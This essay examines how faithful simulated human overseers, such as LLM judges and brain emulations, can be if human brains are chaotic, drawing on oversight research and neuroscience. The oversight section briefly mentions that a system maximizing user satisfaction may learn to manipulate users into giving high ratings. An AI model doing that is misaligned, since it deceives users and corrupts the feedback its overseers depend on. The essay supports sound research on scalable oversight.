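# How faithful simulated human overseers can be if individual brains are chaotic

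## What is a simulated human overseer, and what could it be faithful to?

A simulated human overseer is a computer program that makes judgments a person would otherwise make to train, check or guide an AI system. Some already exist. Researchers routinely use one language model to grade the output of another. Others have only been proposed, such as a program that answers questions as one particular expert would, or a working software copy of a researcher's brain.

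Chaos is one reason to doubt such programs. A chaotic system follows fixed laws, but small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, which is why forecasters can't predict the weather for a particular day a month ahead. If human brains behave this way, no program can predict for long what a given person will think and say. How much that matters depends on what the program has to get right. It might have to give the person's actual next answer, or it might only need to match the person's general tendencies, reproduce the spread of opinion in a group, or make decisions that turn out equally well.

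### Why oversight runs out of people

An AI system in training needs some signal of how well it is doing. In the game of Go, a program can compute this signal because the rules determine who won. Most useful tasks have no such rule, so developers rely on people to demonstrate the task or judge attempts at it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how this fails for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, because one person can neither do them nor take in enough to judge someone else's attempt. Developers could wait several years to see how the economy grew, but that signal would be very slow. User satisfaction is quicker to measure, but a system that maximizes it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

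Even where people can judge, judging can take a lot of their time. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, experts from the relevant occupation compared finished work without knowing who or what had made it, and each comparison took over an hour on average. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, also generate actions and text faster than their users can meaningfully review, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). Users who must approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention.

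Simulation helps most directly by making oversight cheaper and faster. It helps less with tasks that are too hard for the person to judge, because a perfect copy of that person cannot judge them either. Simulation helps with those tasks only if many copies working together, or one copy working for a very long time, can do what the person could not. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes schemes that break a hard task into parts small enough for people to check, but finds it unclear whether they work for loosely defined research problems.

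### Three kinds of simulated overseer

The first kind is part of such a scheme. Christiano and colleagues let a human expert, H, work with several copies of the model in training, X. H receives a question and poses a subquestion, X answers it, and after a fixed number of these exchanges H writes the final answer. X then learns to predict the whole team's answers, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. When X learns by imitation, the scheme is called imitative amplification. In its idealized limit, called HCH, a person consults simulations of themselves who can do the same. To reduce the expert's work, Christiano and colleagues also train a "human predictor", H′, on records of H's decisions, and H′ then replaces H in producing the training data. H′ is literally a simulated overseer, but the experiments don't show how well it could copy a person, because a hand-coded algorithm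 played the part of H.

A more ambitious idea is to simulate a researcher at work. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) considers scanning a particular brain in detail and building software that reproduces its internal workings closely enough to behave in essentially the same way. Nobody has done this for a human brain. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes an approach that needs no scan. A very capable predictive model would receive evidence of a researcher starting a project and output what an observer would see a year later, giving overseers a prediction of the research without the wait. To do that, the model would have to predict the researcher's state over the intervening year.

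The third kind is in everyday use. Developers give a language model a set of criteria, or a full scoring guide, and have it rate another model's output. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built simulated raters to replace the paid workers who choose the better of two answers. The simulated raters cost $6 per thousand judgments, about a fiftieth of the human price. The automated grader in *GDPval* agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes machine labels as sometimes brittle, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small models whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

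### Levels of fidelity

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe approve or refuse requests from an AI agent on a company's computers. The agent repeatedly makes two requests, one to delete last year's log files and one to email the whole customer list. Each rater considers each request on many separate occasions and does not always give the same answer. In the table, the first number in each cell is the probability of approving the deletion, and the second is the probability of approving the email. The numbers are invented.

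| Rater | Real person | Shuffled simulation | Average-only simulation | Most-likely-answer simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 1 / 0 |
| Ben | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 1 / 1 |
| Chloe | 0.3 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0 / 1 |
| Group average | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.67 / 0.67 |

Trajectory fidelity is the most demanding level. If Ben would refuse the deletion on Tuesday and allow it on Wednesday, the simulated Ben must do the same. In a longer task, he must take the same steps in the same order. The table can't show whether a simulation achieves this, because its probabilities don't determine what Ben does on a given day.

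Person-level fidelity requires only that the simulated Ben have the same probabilities of saying yes as the real Ben, 0.6 for the files and 0.7 for the email. The simulated Ben then says yes to deletion about six times in ten, but not necessarily on the same occasions as the real Ben. If their variation is independent, they agree about deletion on any one occasion with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. This is barely better than a coin toss, even though the simulation captures Ben's tendencies on that question exactly. The real Ben, asked again on another day, would match his own earlier answer no more often.

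#### Sampling and the most likely answer

A simulator that samples from Ben's distribution says yes with 60% probability and no with 40%, independently each time. A different simulator could always say yes, because that is Ben's more common answer. This second simulator matches the real Ben more often, on 60% of occasions against the sampler's 52%, but it is a poor likeness because it never stops a deletion, while the real Ben stops four in ten. A test that only counts matching answers would therefore pick the wrong simulator. In the last column of the table, where every rater is simulated by their most common answer, even the group averages are wrong.

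Language models can make the same mistake. *Heads or Tails* (2025) describes a model that should imitate a fair coin but leans very slightly towards heads. If the model always outputs its most probable word, it outputs heads every time. The usual measure of such a gap is the total variation distance, which for a yes/no question is the difference between the two probabilities of a yes. The coin model's distance is 0.5, the largest possible from a fair coin.

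Switching to random draws does not always fix this, because a model's own probabilities may be lopsided. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model was asked for one draw at a time in eight different ways, and its answers were between 0.43 and 0.52 away from the target distribution. Asking it to describe the whole distribution instead reduced the gap to 0.03. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports a similar split for opinion surveys. The probabilities behind a model's answers concentrate on one or two options, while the distribution it describes in words is closer to human opinion. A developer could therefore ask for the description and make the random draws with ordinary software, at least when there is a short list of possible answers, which isn't the case for a researcher's next paragraph.

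The forum post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes a difficulty with simulating a person: each run of the program produces one sampled answer, but finding the probability of a particular answer may take a great many runs. Training by imitation usually requires those probabilities, because a sampled answer that differs from the person's doesn't show whether the program is wrong or has sampled a different answer from the correct distribution.

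#### Groups, averages and outcomes

Population-level fidelity concerns the simulated people as a group. In the shuffled simulation, each simulated rater has someone else's probabilities, so "Ana" answers like Chloe, "Ben" like Ana, and "Chloe" like Ben. The group still has one member who allows the deletion nine times in ten, one who allows it six times in ten, and one who allows it three times in ten. Anyone who saw only the group's answers, with the names removed, could not tell the simulated group from the real one. The simulation has no person-level fidelity, because none of the three has the right probabilities for either question.

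The shuffle in the table moves whole rows, so it also keeps the pattern that the rater most willing to delete files is the least willing to email customers. Shuffling each question separately would preserve the spread of answers to each one but could also lose that pattern. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) use this looser shuffle in *Item-Mean Surrogates* to separate what they call distributional fidelity from individual fidelity.

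Mean fidelity requires even less. The average-only simulation says yes to each request 60% of the time, as the real group does, but it has no cautious or permissive member. A single yes/no answer can't reveal this difference, but it affects how often the three raters disagree. If everyone answers independently, the real raters split on the deletion 81% of the time and the average-only raters 72% of the time. *SteuerLLM* (2026), a project on German tax law, used a real grader of this type. Its three human graders agreed perfectly on only 3 of 20 statements, but the automated grader closely tracked their combined judgment.

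Running one model several times does not simulate several people. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model repeatedly rated sentences containing words such as "only" and "even". Its answers barely varied, even at a randomness setting that many assume gives human-like variety. The little variation there was amounted to noise around one fixed judgment, whereas people differed because they read the sentences differently. Dubois and colleagues had earlier found that a single prompt to GPT-4 agreed with human raters 65% of the time, close to the 66% agreement among the humans themselves, but did not reproduce the humans' variability. They therefore built 13 simulated raters from different models and prompts to imitate differences between people, and reversed a quarter of all choices at random to imitate each person's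 inconsistency. The random reversals are crude because they make a simulated rater as inconsistent on an easy comparison as on a hard one, while Ana, in the example, wavers much less than Ben about deleting files.

A simulation has outcome fidelity if the whole process reaches verdicts, or trains models, as good as those obtained with real people, even if individual answers differ. Suppose emailing the customer list would break a privacy promise, so the right answer is no. If the majority decides, the real and shuffled raters wrongly approve the email equally often, about 70% of the time, and the average-only raters do so 65% of the time. If the company instead sends every privacy question to Ana, who knows the rules best, the real Ana wrongly approves 20% of the time and the shuffled "Ana" 90%. The simulation that always gives Ana's most likely answer never approves, so it does better than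 the real Ana even though it misrepresents her. The same simulation can therefore pass or fail depending on how the process uses its answers.

The other levels are easier to rank. A simulation that matches every person also matches the group, and one that matches the group also matches its average, but the reverse is not true in either case. Researchers often test only the average. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of human respondents, and 35 checked only averages. This is reasonable when a study needs only an average, but it doesn't support a claim about a particular person.

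### Where chaos comes in

Chaos limits trajectory fidelity because no scan captures a brain's state exactly, and in a chaotic brain the leftover error would grow until the copy and the original gave different answers. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that a brain cannot be simulated under a strict definition, which requires the copy's output to stay within a fixed tolerance of the original's. They suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The model's behavior would then be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done.

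That standard is close to person-level fidelity, and chaos rules it out only under some further assumption. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives two. One is that the range of possible behavior may be so large that nobody could work out the probabilities. This is easy to imagine for a year of someone's research, but hard to imagine for Ben's yes or no. The other is that the probabilities themselves may shift chaotically. Ben's 0.6 might be an average over mornings when he would allow almost any deletion and mornings when he would allow almost none, depending on events too small to measure. A simulation could then get the long-run average right but be badly wrong about how likely Ben is to allow a deletion today.

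Chaos would spoil a group's spread of answers, or its average, only if the unpredictable shifts pushed many people the same way, because independent shifts largely cancel out in a big enough group. For chaos to make outcomes worse, a further assumption is needed. Even if Ben alone decides about the log files, a simulation that matches his rate of four refusals in ten requests makes as many mistakes as he does over the long run, only on different days. Its verdicts become worse than his if chaos also makes the probabilities unpredictable, or if the process depends on the exact answer Ben would have given that day.

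## Are individual human brains chaotic?

Parts of the brain almost certainly amplify small disturbances. In a detailed simulation of rat brain tissue, one extra nerve impulse is enough to change the activity of the whole circuit. Nobody has shown that a healthy person's judgments are nearly as sensitive. Most of the direct evidence comes from animals and computer models, and it concerns the timing of impulses, which is very different from an overseer's decision about whether to approve a deletion.

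### Chaos and noise

Suppose two copies of a system start in almost the same state, a small distance d₀ apart. After a time t, the distance between them is typically about d₀ × e^(λt), where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small differences grow. If λ is positive, the system is chaotic, and if it is negative, the copies converge. When λ is positive, small differences double in a time of 0.69/λ, so with an exponent of 2 per second they double about every 0.35 seconds. The growth stops once the copies differ as much as two unrelated states of the system would.

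If the starting error is d₀ and the largest acceptable error is D, a forecast fails after the error has doubled log₂(D/d₀) times. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by only about ten doubling times.

Noise, which is distinct from chaos, comes from the random motion of molecules in the brain. This motion helps determine whether channels in a neuron's membrane open and whether a synapse, the junction between two neurons, passes on a signal. In a brain that wasn't chaotic, noise would make two copies differ by only a limited amount. Two perfectly identical copies of a chaotic brain would stay identical forever if there were no noise. When a brain has both, noise keeps creating small differences and chaos enlarges them, so even a copy made from a perfect scan would diverge from the original.

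It is hard to tell from recordings of neurons whether their activity is random or deterministic. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a model whose output neurons follow deterministic rules, yet their spikes (the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal) look random and come at different times on every trial.

Researchers can turn off the noise in a simulation to test whether the network is chaotic without it. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, did this with a model of a small piece of rat cortex, the brain's outer layer, containing 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They first saved the model's complete state and restarted it twice with the noise on, using different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages were more than half as far apart as in two unrelated runs. They then fixed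 the random numbers, which made the model deterministic, and added a single spike to one neuron. The runs still diverged, though more slowly. Even a tiny pulse of current that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually made the runs diverge, so this network is chaotic even without noise.

Nolte and colleagues also fed each neuron a recording of its earlier input, so that neurons could no longer pass differences on to one another. Without noise, an extra spike caused only a small, brief change. With noise, the voltages still varied, but less than in the connected network. Unreliable synapses were by far the most important source of noise. In a living brain, a spike arriving at one well-studied type of synapse may trigger transmitter release only about 10% of the time.

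### From single neurons to the whole brain

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, reviews the experimental evidence at each scale. It largely follows a 2003 survey, and many of the experiments date from the 1980s and 1990s.

Single neurons can behave chaotically. The equations that Hodgkin and Huxley derived from the squid's giant nerve fiber have steady, regular and chaotic solutions. The fiber itself has shown similar behavior in experiments, although some of the electrical and chemical conditions were far from natural. One neuron in the spiny lobster operates close to the boundary between regular and chaotic firing and can switch between the two.

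Connecting neurons can create chaos or remove it. In the guinea pig's inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem, coupled neurons were clearly chaotic, with small differences in their state doubling every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In other experiments, chaotic neurons became regular once they were part of a network.

Some of the clearest examples of chaos come from the senses. When experimenters flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people, the response at low rates was the same for every flash. Above 9 flashes a second it repeated only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it was chaotic. This series of doublings is a classic route into chaos. In rabbits, activity in the olfactory bulb, which processes smells, went the other way, from chaotic to regular, when the rabbit met a smell it had learned.

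For the whole human brain, the main evidence comes from EEG, which records voltages through electrodes on the head. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary EEG is chaotic, because some kinds of noise produce the same signatures. If it is chaotic, the chaos involves so many variables that its structure is hard to detect in a recording. During epileptic seizures, the activity becomes simpler and clearly chaotic, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

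AI Impacts concludes that chaotic and non-chaotic behavior can both occur at every scale, with rapid switches between them. The evidence can't support a much stronger conclusion, because a collection of cases in which researchers found chaos doesn't show how common chaos is in an ordinary waking brain. Heninger and Johnson also think it likely that at least some part of the brain, in some circumstances, amplifies molecular noise up to large-scale activity, but they acknowledge that this is hard to show. One stable level in between would stop the amplification. Computers have such a level. The voltages in a chip fluctuate, but the circuits hold each bit at 0 or 1, so the fluctuations don't affect the program.

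### Adding a spike to a living brain

The most direct experiment is to disturb one neuron and see how its neighbors respond. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, studied the barrel cortex of living rats, which processes touch from the whiskers. They recorded the voltage inside individual neurons and found that one extra spike in a neuron leads to about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. They also detected a rise in firing in the surrounding network.

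London and colleagues calculate that this amplification keeps a neuron's voltage fluctuating by roughly 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts whatever the animal is sensing, and that these fluctuations carry no information. Exact spike times would then be a poor way to send a message, unless neurons received large, sudden jolts of input, which the team rarely saw. They therefore think that the cortex mainly uses a rate code, in which the number of spikes over some interval carries the information. If they are right, the brain depends little on individual spikes because its sensitivity makes them unpredictable.

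*Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* (Ribeiro, Vakili et al., 2025) describes a related experiment in awake mice. Patterned laser light made one neuron in the visual cortex fire while 100 to 300 others nearby were monitored. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the others fired more than before, and fewer than 1% fired less. The laser usually added between one and seven spikes, which is within a neuron's normal range. Doubling the number of added spikes raised the response by only about a fifth, so even the smallest disturbances had disproportionately large effects.

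A machine-learning program could also use the neighbors' activity to identify, about 60% of the time, which of up to ten neurons the laser had hit, but its accuracy fell quickly when the stimulation ended. The disturbance may have died out, or it may have kept spreading in a different way on each trial, leaving no consistent pattern for the program to recognize. Only the second would be a sign of chaos, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

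Ribeiro and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that the cortex operates near a critical point, the border between activity fading away and sustaining itself. Being near that point would not settle whether the cortex is chaotic. Kanders and Stoop (2018), in *Is cortical criticality unique?*, built a model of 128 neurons and adjusted the strength of its connections to put it below, at and above a critical point. The model was chaotic in all three cases. At the critical point, its largest Lyapunov exponent was 17.8 per second, which means small differences in its state doubled about every 39 milliseconds.

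Some neurons in the barrel cortex are also very consistent. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice touching things with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in windows of a few milliseconds after a touch. The number of spikes per touch varied less than it would if neurons fired at random, and often as little as is mathematically possible for a whole-number count. Some of the apparent noise in other experiments may therefore come from untracked movements and changes in brain state.

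### Why the models disagree

No one can return a living brain to an earlier state and run it again without the extra spike. Researchers can do this with a model, but whether the model is chaotic depends on details that might seem minor.

Many models of cortex are balanced networks, in which excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, so a neuron fires only when a fluctuation pushes it over its threshold. This produces irregular firing like that of real cortex. *Reservoirs of Stability* (Monteforte and Wolf, 2011) studied a simple version in which every connection is inhibitory and a constant outside current supplies the excitation. Extremely small disturbances died out, so the network was stable as measured by its Lyapunov exponents. But deleting a single spike made the network's state diverge exponentially fast from its original path.

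The overall firing rate barely changed. The neurons that should have received the missing spike were inhibited slightly less, so some of them fired early. Their spikes inhibited other neurons, and the rate returned to normal almost at once. Across the whole network, one extra spike made up for the missing one, but the detailed pattern of spikes never recovered. If each neuron receives input from 1,000 others that fire ten times a second, the formula Monteforte and Wolf fitted to their results implies that the difference from the original pattern doubles in less than a tenth of a millisecond. The difference probably grows more slowly in real brains, because their synapses don't act instantly as the model's do.

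Monteforte and Wolf explain the two results by picturing each path the network can take as the center of a narrow tube. A disturbance that stays inside the tube fades, while one that leaves it sends the network onto a rapidly diverging path. The probability that a disturbance of size ε causes this separation is 1 − e^(−ε/ε₀), where ε₀ is the typical radius of a tube. The tubes get narrower as the network gains neurons and connections, and in an infinitely large network any disturbance would leave its tube.

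Kanders and Stoop object to using spike-sized disturbances to estimate Lyapunov exponents, which by definition describe infinitely small ones. Monteforte and Wolf allow for this by calling their growth rate a "pseudo Lyapunov exponent". But the larger disturbances matter for copying a brain, because no scan would have infinitely small errors and synapses fail all the time. A brain could be formally stable and still be impossible to follow spike by spike.

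Whether a network is chaotic also depends on the type of neuron. In *Dynamics and computation in mixed networks containing neurons that accelerate towards spiking*, Manz, Goedeke and Memmesheimer (2018) started with a stable network much like Monteforte and Wolf's and replaced some of its neurons with ones whose voltage, like that of real neurons, rises faster as it nears the spiking threshold. One such neuron was enough to make the network chaotic, and each further one added roughly one more positive Lyapunov exponent, which means another direction in which errors can grow.

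Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, varied how sharply a neuron's voltage rises at the start of a spike. A sharper rise makes each neuron more unstable, and at first it made the network more chaotic, but beyond a certain sharpness the largest Lyapunov exponent fell. Neurons are most sensitive to input during the rise, and a very sharp rise is so brief that input seldom arrives during it. The network then spends long periods close to stability, interrupted by short bursts of intense chaos that involve only a few neurons. They also found this decline in chaos in a model of a full column of cortex with 77,169 neurons, and they argue that real cortical neurons are sharp enough to be in this regime. However, when excitatory connections were strong enough, the network stayed chaotic no matter how sharply its neurons fired.

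Throughout these changes, the neurons' firing rates and the irregularity of their spikes stayed almost the same. Someone recording from such a network could hardly tell whether it was intensely chaotic or nearly stable, which helps explain why decades of recordings have not settled whether real brains are chaotic.

Outside input can also make some of a chaotic network's activity repeatable. Lajoie, Lin and Shea-Brown (2018), in *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive*, repeatedly gave a model of 1,000 neurons the same fluctuating input, starting it from a different random state each time. The largest exponent was positive, so the network as a whole never settled into one repeatable response, but individual neurons often fired at the same moments on every trial. Only a few neurons contributed much to the instability at any given time, and those neurons kept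 changing, so each neuron had periods when its behavior was repeatable. The outside input did not fully explain this, since a single neuron's spikes became less repeatable when it received the same outside input but a scrambled version of its normal network input.

Nolte and colleagues obtained a similar result with their much more realistic model. They gave it spike trains that other researchers had recorded while an animal's whiskers moved. The recordings came from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. A small group of neurons in the model then fired at nearly the same times in every trial, even though the noise was on and the rest of the network's state diverged as fast as before. So a brain could be chaotic and still respond consistently to what a person sees and hears.

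### From spikes to judgments

AI Impacts concludes that the brain can be inherently unpredictable on time scales of less than a second, even with the best possible knowledge of its state. This goes further than the experiments do. Its support for the figure is an observation in a footnote that the slowest doubling time anyone has estimated in the brain is similar to a person's reaction time. That doubling time, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, comes from epileptic seizures.

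How long prediction lasts depends on the starting error as well as the doubling time. If the starting error is a thousandth of the acceptable error, it takes about ten doublings to reach that limit, or three to five seconds at the seizure rate. If it is a millionth, it takes six to ten seconds. Prediction would fail within a second only if the starting error were already at least a tenth to a quarter of the acceptable error.

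Seizures also probably don't reveal much about ordinary thought, since they are measurable only because brain activity becomes unusually simple. Normally, errors in large-scale activity might grow faster or more slowly, or might not grow exponentially at all. The much shorter doubling times from small groups of neurons don't settle this either, because errors can grow very fast in one part of a system and then level off without disrupting the larger pattern. Individual gusts of wind, for example, become unpredictable long before a weather front does.

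Even if large-scale activity diverges, the person may still give the same answer, depending largely on whether the brain averages out the differences between individual spikes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ben approves a request if a "yes" group of 10,000 neurons fires more spikes in one second than a "no" group of the same size. Each neuron fires about ten times, so each group produces about 100,000 spikes. If all the spikes are independent and random, the difference between the two totals typically varies by about 450. When the "yes" group's average rate is 1% higher, it leads by 1,000 spikes on average, and Ben rejects the request only about 1% of the time. When its rate is just 0.1% higher, he rejects it about 41% of the time. Scrambling the spikes therefore rarely changes Ben's answer unless the decision is close to a tie.

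This reassuring result depends on the neurons varying independently. If the average rate of each group also varies by 2% from one occasion to the next, Ben gives the opposite answer about 36% of the time even when the "yes" group has a 1% advantage, and adding more neurons doesn't help. Monteforte and Wolf's simple network supports the reassuring case because its overall rate recovered immediately, but in Nolte and colleagues' more realistic network, fluctuations in the overall firing rate also diverged quickly. In living mice, Ribeiro and colleagues saw large bursts of shared activity, and the spike counts of many neurons varied more than independent random firing would produce.

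Experiments on single neurons show that small disturbances in the brain can sometimes affect behavior. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* recounts that stimulating one neuron in the motor cortex can make a whisker move, and that stimulating one in the barrel cortex has a weak but statistically significant effect on what the animal does. But experimenters chose when and how to stimulate these neurons, and a weak average effect is compatible with no change on most trials. Neither result shows that the brain's own stray spikes regularly change decisions.

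Asking a person the same question twice tests everything from molecules to the final answer at once, but it can't separate chaos from noise or an ordinary change of mood. The evidence on neurons suggests that answers are most likely to differ when a person lacks steady input and the decision is close. A researcher choosing which of several equally promising ideas to try next is in that position. A small disturbance is much more likely to change that choice than the judgment of someone reading a request that clearly breaks a rule, who has steady input and a clear-cut decision.

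## What does chaos rule out in a copy of a person, and what does it leave possible?

If a person's brain is chaotic, any copy will soon stop giving the same answers as the original, and better measurement will delay this only slightly. This limit applies only to trajectory fidelity, which is how closely the copy matches the person's individual answers over time. A copy that can't predict what the person will say this afternoon may still approve and refuse requests as often as they do, if their tendencies are stable enough to copy.

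### How long a copy can keep up

Suppose a scan captures Ben's brain with an error δ, and the copy starts to answer differently once the error reaches Δ. Setting the grown error, δ × e^(λt), equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

*Predictability*, by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, points out that T depends mainly on λ, because the logarithm greatly weakens the effect of δ and Δ.

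At the doubling times from epileptic seizures, used here only as an illustration, a copy with a starting error of one part in a million stays close to the original for 6 to 10 seconds. Following Ben for a minute, even at the slower rate, would require a scan accurate to about one part in 10³⁶. No improvement in technology would make such a scan possible, because quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, as *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) emphasizes.

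The size of error that matters, Δ, depends on the question. If a request clearly breaks a rule, Δ may be so large that the copy and the original keep agreeing about it however much their neural activity diverges.

How fast errors grow also depends on what the forecast is about. The atmosphere as a whole probably has a large Lyapunov exponent because of small-scale turbulence, but forecasters can predict its large-scale behavior well for several days, as *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* notes. The exponent measures the growth rate of extremely small errors, and larger ones can grow much more slowly. According to *Predictability in the large*, the horizon for large-scale features may have no relation to the largest exponent. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017), a review of atmospheric models, finds that errors of realistic size generally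 don't follow the simple exponential formula. A copy might therefore follow Ben's train of thought for much longer than one would estimate from the seizure figures.

Machine learning may also help forecasters get closer to the limit. *Large-scale statistical forecasting models reassess the unpredictability of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems and argues that large models learn an unexpected amount from long observations of a system. But each of those systems had only a few variables, while a brain has billions of neurons.

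### Why statistics can survive

Repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) produces a chaotic sequence, in which a small error doubles at each step on average. Two sequences that start a millionth apart become unrelated after about 20 steps. Yet in the long run about 20% of the values in both are above 0.9, as in almost every other sequence the rule can produce. Someone who knows the rule but has only a rough idea of the starting number can't predict the hundredth value, but can calculate the probability that it falls in a given range.

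Weather and climate differ in a similar way. According to Heninger and Johnson, beyond about ten days, historical records predict a place's weather better than detailed atmospheric simulations do. The records show how often it rains in July, though not whether it will rain on a particular day next July. Heninger and Johnson also think it is fairly easy to sample from the statistics of a relatively simple chaotic system to produce behavior that resembles the original.

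To reproduce the statistics, a copy has to get the rule right, but small errors in the current state matter much less. An expert consulted for The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* made a related point about the Lorenz system, a simplified model of moving air with three changing quantities and three fixed settings. Nobody can predict its state far in the future, but while the settings stay fixed, the state remains within a tiny part of the space it could in theory occupy. In a person, the closest thing to the settings is probably the brain's wiring, which holds memories and habits, and the state is the pattern of activity at a given moment. If a copy has Ben's wiring but a slightly wrong state, what it thinks and does that afternoon will soon differ from what he does, whereas errors in the wiring may give it different opinions.

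Other experts in the article argued that brains are better regulated than the weather because they have many mechanisms that detect and correct departures from normal function. The neuroscientist Kanaka Rajan added that neural circuits can reduce their own chaos when a person pays attention. These arguments make it more plausible that a person's judgments have stable statistics, but the article was about treating brain disorders, and none of the experts had measured how stable judgments are.

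### Does the fine detail average out?

A brain emulation can't include every atom, so it must leave out some detail without spoiling the result. This requires what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that there is a scale at which the finer detail stops mattering. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and fades, for example, without following each atom. Sandberg and Bostrom say this doesn't work for turbulence, because small eddies keep affecting large ones. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain lacks scale separation.

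When experts at a 2007 workshop were polled on how much detail an emulation would need, most answers fell between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations within each cell.

AI Impacts doubts that any such level of detail is enough. It argues that finer detail averages out only at a scale that isn't chaotic, and the brain can be chaotic at every scale. If single neurons amplify small differences, a model has to include their proteins. If the proteins amplify still smaller differences, it has to include atoms, and emulating a particular brain's future behavior becomes impossible.

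The argument works against trajectory fidelity, but a model can replace small details with random numbers that have the same statistics, rather than track them or show that they cancel out. To imitate an unreliable synapse, for example, it can draw a random number for each spike instead of simulating molecules. If the simulated network amplifies one of these draws into a different decision, that isn't an error in the model, because a real network would amplify molecular noise in the same way.

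A copy can therefore be faithful to a person even if the brain is chaotic at every scale. Such a copy fails only if the statistics of the small details change in ways the model leaves out. Heninger and Johnson concede in a footnote that predictable statistics can make a simplified model possible, so the disagreement is about how predictable the brain's statistics are.

Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria for a successful emulation don't require trajectory fidelity either. An emulation of an individual brain should keep most of the person's memories and skills, and its activity should resemble that person's more than anyone else's. Another criterion, in its most demanding version, is that people who know the original can't tell whether the person or the emulation is responding. These criteria may be too weak for an overseer. Ben's friends would probably not notice if his copy approved 70% of deletions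 instead of 60%, but the company relying on the copy might.

### When the probabilities themselves shift

AI Impacts' most serious objection is that there may be no stable statistics to copy. A person's range of possible behavior may be enormous. If a writer has ten reasonable choices for each of 300 words, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible pages, and no collection of the writer's work could show how likely each one is. The brain may also be multistable, or able to settle into patterns of activity with different statistics depending on how it starts. And the statistics may be non-stationary, which means they change over time. If they change chaotically, a tiny error in a scan could affect the odds of each answer as well as the answer itself, so even a forecast of the odds would eventually fail. AI Impacts thinks chaotic brain activity is often both multistable and non-stationary.

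A simulator can sample from a vast space of possible pages without a table of their probabilities. Each run of an emulation produces one page, and a language model generates a page one word at a time. The size of the space does make a simulator harder to train, because most situations in which it has to imitate the person will be missing from the records.

Shifting odds are a bigger problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ben approves 90% of deletions on half of his mornings and 30% on the other half. If the company asks him about one deletion on a randomly chosen morning, he approves it with probability 0.6, and a simulation that always uses 0.6 is exactly right. If it asks about ten deletions in one morning, Ben approves all ten about 17% of the time but the simulation does so only 0.6% of the time, so it greatly underestimates the risk that he will let everything through.

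A better simulation would first pick the kind of morning at random, then use the matching odds for all ten requests. It wouldn't need to predict which kind of morning Ben will have today. Even if chaos in his brain determined that, the simulation would be accurate as long as half his mornings were permissive in the long run.

This solution fails if there is no long run. A chance event might determine whether Ben has a conversation that permanently changes his view of privacy. His life will contain only one such sequence of events, so his past answers can't show how likely the change was. The problem is worse for a researcher who thinks alone for weeks, because each idea affects the ones that follow. AI Impacts says it is hard to find out whether the odds shift chaotically, and it doesn't strongly claim that they do.

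#### Uncertainty without probabilities

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, distinguishes between randomness with known probabilities and uncertainty without them. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the odds very accurately. There is no agreed way to calculate the probability that humans will make contact with aliens in the next 500 years. Economists call this second kind Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Someone facing it might give only a range of probabilities, such as a 10% to 30% chance that a homeowner will default on a mortgage.

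Aaronson imagines a program that fails only when its random-number generator produces 3456. The programmer can calculate how rarely that will happen. If the program instead fails when a user types 3456, the programmer can't calculate the risk, because some user may need to type that number. Similarly, a company can plan around a simulated overseer that makes mistakes at a known rate, but not around one whose error rate could be almost anything tomorrow.

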